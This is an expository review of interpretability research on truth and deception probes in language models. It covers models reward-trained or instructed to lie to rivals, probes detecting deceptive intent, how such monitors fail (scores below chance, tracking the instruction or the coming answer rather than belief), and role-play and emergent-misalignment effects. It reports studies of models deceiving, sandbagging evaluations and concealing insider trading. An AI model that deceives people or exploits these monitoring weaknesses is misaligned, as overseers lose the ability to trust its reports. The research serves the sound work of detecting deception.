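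Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Others only had a system prompt with instructions to deceive rivals. A reward-trained Gemma-2-9B answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At its final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

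One might suspect that the mixed probe is only the ally probe with its sign reversed. In that case the cosine between the two directions would be −1, but at the final layer of four reward-trained models it lay between 0.53 and 0.59. A mixed probe also can't get its labels right by adding up the prescribed answer and the listener's role. The true bit matches the prescribed answer for an ally and contradicts it for a rival, and no weighted sum of the two features gives the right result in all four combinations. (Jayabahu kept no scores for the mixed probe on held-out ally trials, so its success with both listeners is likely but not certain.)

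The reversal also happens late in the network. In Gemma, the ally probe worked on rival trials through layer 16 of 42. In one run, its AUROC had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 and to 0.008 by layer 27. The reversal happens late in training too. In three runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the ally probe at the final layer still had a perfect AUROC when the model lied to rivals 90% of the time, and it collapsed only as the model came to lie almost every time. Truth remained readable in the middle layers throughout, with an AUROC of at least 0.86.

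Two other models learned a simpler policy. They gave allies the true bit and gave every rival the same bit, which is false about half the time. The prescribed answer on their rival trials was still the opposite of the truth, yet their ally probes didn't reverse and scored 0.815 and 0.969. This suggests that a probe reverses because of the answer the model is preparing, not the answer the task calls for. A model that ignores the true bit on rival trials never computes a reversed answer for the probe to pick up. A better test would use a model that usually follows the rules and check whether, when it slips, the probe's score matches the prescribed answer or the answer the model gives. Jayabahu's results don't include that comparison.

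Jayabahu compared eight pairs of models from families other than Llama, all of which played the game perfectly. Every ally probe scored 0.000 just before the answer, whether the model had learned to lie through reward or had only been instructed to. Earlier results from Llama-3.1-8B had suggested that training a model to deceive hides the truth in a way that instructions do not, since the ally probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained version and at least 0.985 on the instructed one. But the instructed version also lied less reliably.

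### One set of trials, two probes

When researchers refit a probe for each prompt, perfect aliasing can also make some wordings appear to invert the model's representation of truth. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and gave each to Llama-3.1-8B, using a simpler game without the letter code. He fitted one probe on a reference version and kept it frozen for the other 14, where its AUROCs on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes refitted on each version's own ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same rival trials.

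The largest gap came from an instruction to lie to rivals every time. The refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, though both had classified that version's held-out ally trials perfectly. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the gap either, because the refitted probe scored 0.998 under another version where the model lied to rivals almost exactly as often (about 80% of the time).

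Two probes can agree completely on ally trials and disagree on rival trials because the ally trials don't determine a single direction. Each refitted probe had 4,096 weights and only about 350 ally trials to fit, so many directions would have separated the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression picks one of them, and a small change in the activations can switch it from a direction dominated by the true bit to one dominated by the coming answer. The activations did change between versions, and from layer 16 on they changed more for rivals than for allies, but the direction that ranked rival trials correctly was still there.

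This result gives truth probes some support. One direction kept ranking the bit correctly across 14 wordings while the model was mostly lying about it, as a direction that tracks belief should. But all the wordings belonged to one game. When Jayabahu applied a frozen mixed probe from the letter-code game to the harder task described next, its score fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000 there.

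### When the model has to work out the bit

The biggest limit on these results is that the prompt states the bit. A probe that recovers it may be reading a copy of the word "1" that the network has carried forward, rather than a belief.

Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, in one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit here is 0, but it would flip if the quantities were swapped or if the rule used "more" instead of "fewer". Neither which queue holds more nor which word the rule uses determines the bit alone, and no weighted sum of the two does either.

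In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, mixed probes performed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas they could read a stated bit by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes could perfectly read which quantity was larger and the direction of the rule. Linear probes could read both of these inputs well before they could read the result, so the mixed probes were probably reading something the model had computed. A probe fitted on two of the four question templates also worked on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 on.

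But this model played the game badly. It answered only 73% of ally trials correctly and lied on 55% of rival trials, and the ally probe fell only to 0.374. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to deceive about an inferred bit failed. So nobody has yet shown the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 for a fact the model had to work out, let alone for one it learned in pretraining, where a stored belief would have to come from.

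The comparison between ally and mixed probes isn't quite fair, either. The mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the ally probes about 350, and only the mixed probes' examples included rivals. The score of 1.000 shows that the true bit was linearly readable, but finding out how much of the improvement came from separating the labels would take a comparison with equal amounts of data.

It also doesn't show that the model used the direction. To test this, Jayabahu added multiples of each probe's direction to the activations. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, pushing along the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In an instructed Gemma, on rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 0.37 to 0.52 with pushes along the mixed direction and from 0.16 to 0.93 with pushes along the ally direction. So the mixed direction,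 which was the better probe for truth, had less influence on the model's answers. This would make sense if the ally direction is more closely tied to the answer the model is about to give, but the test can't confirm that, because pushing every trial the same way may just bias the model towards one answer.

### Where the lie enters

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) used ordinary factual statements of the kind Marks and Tegmark collected, rather than artificial secret bits like Jayabahu's. A neutral prompt asked for a verdict of "True" or "False". A truthful prompt told the model it was an honest assistant and should assess the statement correctly, and a deceptive prompt told it that it was dishonest and should assess the statement incorrectly. The researchers fitted separate probes for each prompt at every layer, using the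 last token before the answer. Probe accuracy was high under all three prompts and peaked at around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

The probes predicted the answer the model was instructed to give, so under the deceptive prompt the label was "False" for every true statement. Within that prompt, the label is the exact opposite of the truth. In logistic regression, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so if the weights w best predict truth, then −w best predicts the instructed answer, with the same accuracy. Long and colleagues could therefore have reported the same curves as evidence that truth is readable under all three prompts. They do conclude that the factual signal survives and that a later step selects the opposite word, but the probe results alone can't establish this, because they would be the same if the model's activations encoded only the coming answer.

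Models told to lie often answered correctly anyway. Under the deceptive prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still judged 10% of affirmative statements and 32% of negated ones correctly. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged 44% of negated statements correctly, compared with 95% under the truthful prompt, and Mistral-7B judged 92% of affirmative statements correctly despite the instruction to lie. Trials like these, where the model didn't give the instructed answer, could show whether a probe's output tracks the instruction or the model's actual answer.

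To find where the representations change, Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They averaged the features over all statements under each prompt. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages moved apart between layers 10 and 16. The distance between them peaked at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. These results show where the instruction changes the representations, but not that the representation of truth reverses there, because an average over true and false statements mostly captures a shift that all of them share, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Some of the most responsive features were active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other, so they seem to represent which instruction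 the model was given.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured the flip directly. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, under both an honest prompt and a prompt to lie, and compared the two resulting directions at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9, became orthogonal, and ended up almost opposite. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's position, so it isn't specific to lying.

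They call this a rotation, but nothing has to rotate to produce it. Suppose that truth lies along one direction with strength α and the coming answer lies along a perpendicular direction with strength β. The honest prompt then gives the direction αu + βv and the lying prompt gives αu − βv, where u and v have length 1. The cosine between them is

$$\frac{\alpha^2 - \beta^2}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}$$

If β grows from layer to layer while α stays fixed, the cosine falls from 1 through 0 towards −1, even though the truth signal hasn't changed. Jayabahu's results fit this explanation, since the ally probe works in the middle layers and reverses in later ones, while the mixed probe works throughout.

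Mallen and colleagues had found much the same with models they fine-tuned to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on prompts with "Alice", which the models answered correctly. On Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer, while probes on later layers were less predictable. A truth probe at the end of the network is therefore at the greatest risk of tracking the answer the model gives instead of the correct one.

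Even a probe at a good layer may give weight to features that the model hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used Long and colleagues' deceptive prompt and split a probe of Bürger and colleagues' design into sparse features. Of the 100 features with the most weight in the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected Gemma's choice between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features important to both the probe and that choice flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. The flips didn't make the model more honest, and the shared features seem to have been pushing it towards the word "True" whether or not that was correct.

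### Probes fitted on the instruction itself

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) aimed to detect a model's intention to deceive, not just the falsity of a sentence. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. The experimenter inserts a factual statement, such as one about blue whales, as the model's reply to two different prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the reply. The last five tokens of the reply are left out, so what remains is usually a fragment like "The blue whale is the", which doesn't show whether the statement is true.

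This is one of the two probes in the stress test that learned to detect which order the model had received. Researchers hope that the state produced by an instruction to deceive also arises when a model deceives for its own reasons. Early results were encouraging, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in an evaluation. But the probes also flagged fiction and role-play, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that theirs responded partly to whether the scenario was related to deception.

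Jayabahu gives a formula for how well the instruction can stand in for lying. Consider the cases where the deceptive instruction asks for a lie. If the model lies at a rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and each covers half the data, then "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree at a rate of

$$\gamma = \tfrac12\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of replies under each, the agreement between the instruction and whether the reply is false is 0.785. For a perfectly obedient model the agreement is 1, and no probe fitted to the data can separate the instruction from the falsity of the reply. When the experimenter inserts the same statements after both instructions, the replies are false equally often under each, so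 the agreement is exactly ½ and a probe trained on the instruction labels learns nothing about whether the reply is false.

To test whether instruction probes track lying anyway, Jayabahu let models write their own replies, then compared trials on which a model obeyed an instruction to lie with trials on which it told the truth despite the instruction. Jayabahu trained each probe on four wordings of the instruction and tested it on a fifth. Only two wordings produced enough truthful replies for a test. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one, slightly better than chance, and 0.080 for the other, which means the probe almost always ranked lies and truthful replies in the wrong order. Yang, Chan and colleagues found something similar without a trained probe. When the model tried to follow an instruction to lie but failed, its activations were still close to those for successful lies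 along the direction that separates honest from lying prompts.

If these probes read the instruction, their performance should depend heavily on its wording, and it does. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different pairs of prompts, sets of facts, layers and choices of token, and scored them on the same three deception datasets. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the AUROCs, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

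The 70.6% figure is about differences between probes, not how much of a probe's score on any one reply comes from the prompt. It also depends on what the experimenters chose to vary. They tried only three layers on Gemma, while their prompts described lies ranging from white lies to forgery. A narrower range of prompts would have explained less of the variation. Still, the wording probably wouldn't matter this much if every probe were finding the same truth direction.

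Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, and that different kinds of deception involve different intents. The experiment can't distinguish detecting intent from detecting the instruction, because the model never acts on any intent when someone else supplies its reply. Their tests on synthetic data offer some support for their conclusion. A probe fitted on prompts for one kind of deception, such as evasion, ranked among the top three of 16 on that kind in half the cases, far more often than chance. But the synthetic replies also came from prompts that asked for that behaviour in different words, so a probe that detected the request would do well too.

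### Scores below chance

The standard instruction probe had an AUROC of only 0.374 on one of Natarajan and colleagues' datasets, in which a model under pressure lies about facts it knows. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about a software fault before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe that tracked the prescribed answer would make the same mistake on the expectation-inverted data described earlier.

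A score near zero, like Jayabahu's 0.006, is strong evidence that the activations still contain information related to truth, since without it the probe would score about 0.5. But this information could be just the answer the model is about to give, which is the truth reversed. The score therefore can't show that the model has hidden what it believes, or that it still represents the belief apart from the lie. Showing the latter requires a probe that ranks true answers higher in both honest and dishonest contexts, so the mixed probe's 1.000 is stronger evidence for it than the ally probe's 0.006.

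A moderate score like 0.374 is less informative because it may come from a mixture in which some kinds of lie reverse the ranking and others don't. An average across models can be even less informative. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which deception probes averaged 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning, with a standard deviation of 0.261, so the probes can't all have failed in the same way. Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused either result, and in the Taufeeque study the representations may really have drifted.

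A monitor also can't fix a probe that scores below chance by flipping its sign. The flipped probe would be right when the model lies and wrong when it is honest, so its user would already have to know whether the model was lying. Mixed-context fitting avoids this, but it needs labelled examples of the model's lies, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying.

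## Truth within a context and the view of a character

Besides telling a model how to answer, a prompt can supply evidence about a claim, set up a fiction, or assign a character whose view the model is supposed to give. Bayes' rule shows why evidence, fiction and characters call for different responses. For a claim h and a context c,

$$\frac{P(h \mid c)}{P(\neg h \mid c)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \frac{P(c \mid h)}{P(c \mid \neg h)}$$

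The last factor is the probability of the text if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an inspector who is right nine times out of ten reports that a bridge is safe. The factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 90%. A novelist who puts Paris in Japan would write the same sentence wherever Paris was, so the factor is 1 and the sentence should not change a reader's beliefs about where Paris is. The factor is also 1 for a prompt that asks for answers from a man who thinks Paris is in Japan.

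Many texts do several of these things at once. A novel can describe the streets of London accurately, and "my doctor thinks it's an allergy" both reports one person's view and gives evidence that it is an allergy.

### Premises that matter and premises that don't

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to evidence in roughly this way. They used school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt gave some premises, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and stated that each was correct or incorrect. It ended by stating that one of the two answers was correct or incorrect, and the probe read the activations at that last word. The probability of an answer combined the probe's outputs for the two endings:

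$$p(h) = \tfrac12\left[1 + p(x^{+}) - p(x^{-})\right]$$

They fitted some probes on prompts without any premises. In Llama-2-7B, one of these, a logistic regression, gave right answers an average probability of 0.78 and wrong answers 0.24 when the prompt affirmed the premises. When the prompt called the premises incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41. The model may have been able to answer many of the questions without the premises, so the premises needn't explain the whole gap. But they do explain why it narrowed, so a direction fitted without premises still responded to them.

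However, the probe also responded to irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated statements and compared the change in the reading with the change that the real premises caused. On average, random characters had 1.04 times the effect of the real premises on this probe, and unrelated statements had 0.90 times the effect. A rational believer would score 0 on both. Fitting the probe on prompts that included premises reduced the figures to between 0.5 and 0.6. These figures would also include any shift towards "correct" that was the same for every answer, so they don't show how often the ranking of the answers changed.

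A premise that the prompt calls incorrect is more difficult, because there are two sensible ways to treat it. One is to take the prompt at its word, so that the premise no longer supports the answer. The other is to ignore the prompt's verdict and rely on one's own opinion of the premise. If q⁺ is the affirmed premise and q⁻ is the same premise called incorrect, then the ratio

$$x = \frac{p(h; q^{-}) - p(h)}{p(h; q^{+}) - p(h)}$$

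should be 0 or less for a trusting reader and 1 for an independent one. Schouten and colleagues measured the departure from trust as max(x, 0) and the departure from independence as |x − 1|. The two always add up to at least 1, so no probe can do well on both.

On the science questions, a probe fitted with premises departed from trust by only 0.08 and from independence by 1.16. Its scores followed the prompt, even where the model had presumably learned that New York is in the northern hemisphere. On a second dataset, in which the premises describe a photograph, the pattern reversed, and the probe departed from trust by 0.79 and from independence by 0.28. This can't be independence, because the model had no access to the photograph and so no prior belief about it. If the description "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect, there is little reason to think the children are wet.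 Yet claims supported by the description scored an average of 0.81 when the prompt called the description incorrect, compared with 0.90 after correct descriptions. This looks more like the old problem with "not", in which the probe's score reflects a sentence's subject matter but not its negation.

Schouten and colleagues also looked for, but did not find, a layer where the probe's reading did not depend on the premises but still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Such a layer would be the natural place to find a stored belief before the context affected it. In the later layers of one model, OLMo, the instruction-tuned version tended more than the base version to treat the prompt's assertions as true. All four models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model might be better at ignoring random characters.

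Another experiment supports the belief reading. The researchers pushed the activations of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along the probe's direction. The probability of answers that the premises supported fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers that they contradicted rose. The model therefore seems to use a premise's position along this direction to determine the answer's position. But the researchers used the same direction to measure the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's own answers would have changed.

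### Does context rotate the truth vector?

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, looked at the geometry. They gave four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters a statement, either alone or with a passage such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, and instructed the model to write something that supported the statement or something that refuted it. For each statement, they took the activation just before the model began a true text and subtracted the one before it began a false text. This gave a truth vector v without context and another, v′, with context. They then compared the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them:

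$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v \cdot v'}{|v|\,|v'|}$$

The vectors were close to orthogonal in the early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then stayed about the same or grew. Context usually made the vector longer, especially in the middle layers. Passages written to contradict the model's stored knowledge rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with that knowledge. In Llama's last layer, contradicting passages rotated it 13 to 22 degrees more than five kinds of irrelevant text did. The effect of agreeing passages ranged from 10 degrees less rotation than the irrelevant text to 2 degrees more.

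However, these measurements don't depend on which statements are true. The true text is the supporting one for a true statement and the refuting one for a false statement, so changing a statement's label from true to false reverses both v and v′ and leaves their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues would have got identical numbers if every truth label in their data had been wrong. They measured how a passage changes the model's representation of an instruction to argue for or against a claim, and they kept only the statements on which the model followed that instruction every time. The finding that a passage has the largest effect when it conflicts with stored knowledge is still informative. But the effect is on how the model represents the answer it was told to give, so the results can't show that evidence rotates a representation of belief.

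### Claims from fiction

Ying and colleagues' probes, fitted on ordinary facts, also gave high scores to claims that are true only in a story. We would expect this from a probe that reads truth within a context, although nothing in the prompt had set up the story.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared how 16 models represent fictional and real claims by fitting a probe to separate true statements from all others. When they relabelled statements from familiar fiction as true and refitted the probe, at most 8.2% of its classifications changed. Relabelling unfamiliar statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", changed up to 40%. They concluded that models consistently distinguish familiar fiction from fact, while unfamiliar claims make the boundary less stable.

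The paper's own check on spelling suggests a simpler explanation. The invented names had almost the same letter patterns as real ones, while names from fiction had noticeably different patterns, so a probe could have distinguished the fictional statements partly by how their names are spelled. The experiment also changed only the labels and kept the model's activations the same, so it doesn't show whether the activations for "Paris is in France" would change if the prompt opened a novel in which that statement is false.

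### Alice's opinion and Bob's mistakes

The concern that a probe might pick up somebody else's opinion dates from the early work on unsupervised probes. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the formula Burns and colleagues minimised can't single out knowledge. A probe could track any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, by outputting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the formula are zero and the probe gets a perfect score.

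They then found the same thing in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added a sentence saying that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was actually positive. A supervised probe still predicted the review's actual sentiment well, so the activations contained both pieces of information. In a subtler version, Alice answered questions about a text's topic correctly unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The runs of Burns and colleagues' method differed only in their random starting point, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for companies before she had stated any opinion.

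Farquhar and colleagues argued that this problem would persist. Predicting internet text requires keeping track of what different people believe, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge, so a search for consistency could find either. Their film experiment is weaker support for this than it appears, because the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. That makes her opinion look like evidence and makes it the expected answer. They acknowledge that the probe may not have represented Alice at all, since it could have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

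Mallen and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. Their models learned to make specific, fairly plausible errors only when the name Bob appears. In addition problems with Bob's name, for instance, they accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. This is better than reversing every answer, because a probe can't get Bob's questions right or wrong just by flipping its sign.

They measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

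$$\frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

The score is the AUROC for correct answers on Bob's questions. The ceiling comes from a probe that predicts correct answers for Alice, who doesn't make Bob's mistakes, and the floor comes from a probe trained to predict what Bob would say. In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them, and it recovered 89% when the questions weren't harder than the training ones. Probes trained on Bob's answers and tested on Alice's questions didn't simply follow the model's output either.

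So a model can give a character's answer while its middle layers mostly represent the correct one. But Bob is barely a character, since the prompts contain his name and nothing about his life or opinions. Each model learned one kind of mistake from a short round of fine-tuning. A late step that replaces the right answer whenever "Bob" appears could explain the results. A prompt that describes a person's whole outlook might change the computation much earlier.

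Prompt wording also mattered. When Mallen and colleagues varied it with one model, the share that the unsupervised probes recovered fell from about 60% to almost zero. Most of that share returned when every prompt ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. This fits the earlier finding that asking for a judgement brings different kinds of truth closer together.

### Conversations that turn facts around

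Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a probe through conversations in which a chatbot gradually takes on a role. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They asked yes-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Their summary measure, the margin, adds up how much higher the probe scores the factual answer than the other one:

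$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \left[\phi(q, a^{+}) - \phi(q, a^{-})\right]$$

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the false one. A negative margin means the false answers score higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a deliberately easy case. A user announces that it's opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, in which the model makes false claims, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. A probe fitted without this preamble separated factual from false answers cleanly before the announcement. It did much worse after the announcement, and after the examples it ranked false answers above factual ones. A probe for ethical questions reversed in the same way. The researchers say such a probe may have been detecting which reply is appropriate, which normally matches the facts.

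They therefore fitted a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day preamble, all labelled by the real facts, as Jayabahu did with mixed-context fitting. The resulting direction stays correct with the preamble, and they used it for the rest of the study.

The next two conversations were scripts that Gemma hadn't written. In one, from earlier published research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same throughout on general science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers followed a similar pattern.

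| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness talk | After the chakras talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The topic questions reversed in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, with the user's side changed only where those replies required it. The reversal was present from about the layer where the probe could read factual truth reliably and continued through the later layers.

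In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. It's hard to see how evidence could cause this. By the later turns the model has read the arguments from both sides, and a rational reader would settle on a view and perhaps adjust it a little with each new point, rather than become convinced of each side in turn.

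Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it, and a story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious changed it somewhat more. A text full of false claims therefore isn't enough to reverse the probe's output. The effect seems to depend on whether the text presents the model itself as making those claims.

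A single exchange could partly undo the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the user asks the model to review its answers for problems and the model criticises them. The margin on chakra questions moved back towards the factual answers but did not become positive. The margin on general science questions unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly.

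The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Larger models may adapt more readily to a role, or the smallest may have been too weak to follow the conversation. Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, also reversed on opposite day. But it got only 52% of the consciousness questions right to begin with, so a longer conversation had nothing to reverse.

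A conversation could also change the effect of pushing activations along a direction. The researchers used a separate direction, fitted just before the answer. With no conversation, pushing along it biased Gemma towards "Yes" on chakra questions, but after the conversation the same push biased it towards "No". The effect on the consciousness questions stayed about the same.

### The role-play account

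Lampinen and colleagues explain their results as role-play. Murray Shanahan, one of the team, had argued with others in 2023 that a chatbot's conversational behaviour is best described as playing a part suggested by the text rather than expressing convictions. On this account, the model's internal representations reorganise to suit the part. This explains the argument between the two copies, the small effect of stories and the similarity between scripted and live conversations. It also explains the results on general facts, since a mystic who believes in chakras can still agree with everyone else about sound in a vacuum. A chatbot that has declared itself a god, however, would be expected to do worse on questions about what kind of system it is.

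The account fits the results, but it doesn't specify in advance which facts a role should change, or why one turn of self-criticism restores only part of the original margin. The experiments also cover only a handful of conversations, and asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. Because the probe reads an answer that is already in the text, Lampinen and colleagues couldn't easily test whether the direction causes the model's answers. Their experiment with pushes used a different position, so it doesn't settle the question. Some of the answers they label as factual are also open to dispute. One is the model's denial that it has subjective experiences, which many philosophers would hesitate to call simply true, so the chakras conversation is the cleaner case.

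### Playing Darwin

Historical characters held some false beliefs, so they can be used to test whether a probe reads what is true or what the character thinks. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3 8B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical people of past eras, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. Since all 240 statements are false, a probe that reads truth should score both sets similarly, while a probe that reads the character's view should score the believed ones much higher.

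The models played their parts well. With a prompt that described the character's life, manner and knowledge, Llama gave in-character answers to every question about who it was. The probe, fitted on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements, changed much less. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far each set's average score moved when the character was introduced and subtracted one movement from the other:

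$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

In layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 on the probe's scale, and it was positive for all 15 characters. When 32 questions and answers about the person's life replaced the description, the gap was 0.46. At layer 30, scores fell for every kind of statement once the character was in place, by 0.91 for the believed falsehoods and by 1.88 for the rejected ones. The positive gap therefore mostly reflects a smaller drop for the character's false beliefs, and doesn't mean that the probe scored the aether as true.

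The probe was fitted on bare text. On chat prompts, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30. The falls at layer 30 are therefore hard to interpret, and the tests with irrelevant text on Llama seem to come from the same layer. In those tests the gap was 0.88 with facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about the other characters and about 0.35 with encyclopaedia facts. Facts about the other characters thus produced three-quarters of the effect, perhaps because nearly all those characters also lived in the past. Qwen gave a cleaner result, with a gap of 1.18 for facts about the right person and none for facts about the others.

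Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model represents "the character would agree with this" and "this is true" as the same property. They fitted a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods that Victorians believed from those they rejected. It was 95% accurate, and the cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, about what two random directions would give. A low cosine alone is weak evidence, but the truth probe also gave the two groups similar average scores, −1.10 for the believed falsehoods and −0.97 for the rejected ones, compared with 0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are true now. These scores seem to come from the model without a character. If so, they show that Llama represents what Victorians believed separately from what is true, but not that the two remain separate while it speaks as a Victorian.

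Training the character into the weights with ordinary fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of falsehoods the character believes by only 0.05. On this scale, 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the model stood by the falsehoods 14% of the time, and it often gave way while staying in character. A longer procedure called Open Character Training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model stood by the claims 62% of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the scores of falsehoods that deny or praise historical atrocities by 0.28, although nobody had assigned the model a character.

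### Changed belief or simulated belief

The results for Gemma and Llama seem to conflict. A conversation about chakras reversed the probe's readings in Gemma, while a prompt to play Darwin barely raised the readings in Llama for claims Darwin got wrong. The position of the probe might explain some of the difference, since Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers and Sturgeon and colleagues read statements in the user's message, though Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing the statements in the model's reply had little effect.

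A more likely reason is that the chatbot in the chakras script had already made many false claims on the topic of the questions, while the prompt for Darwin described who he was and never mentioned the aether. Models learn to predict text in which false statements tend to follow other false ones, and Ravfogel and colleagues use this to explain the origin of truth directions. A run of false claims on one topic may well affect how a model represents the next claim. This explanation has limits, because the stories were also full of false claims and had little effect. It would be easy to test with a prompt in which Darwin has already spent several turns defending the aether.

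Simulated belief is the better description of most of these cases. Someone who had really changed her mind wouldn't change it back each time another speaker took over, or give up most of her new claims at the first mild objection. The contexts also didn't offer much evidence. For example, a chatbot's earlier remarks about chakras are its own words repeated back to it, so they should count as almost no evidence. Open Character Training and emergent misalignment are harder to describe as simulation, because the models defended their false claims and reasoned from them. But those changes are in the weights, so we can infer little from them about what a prompt can do.

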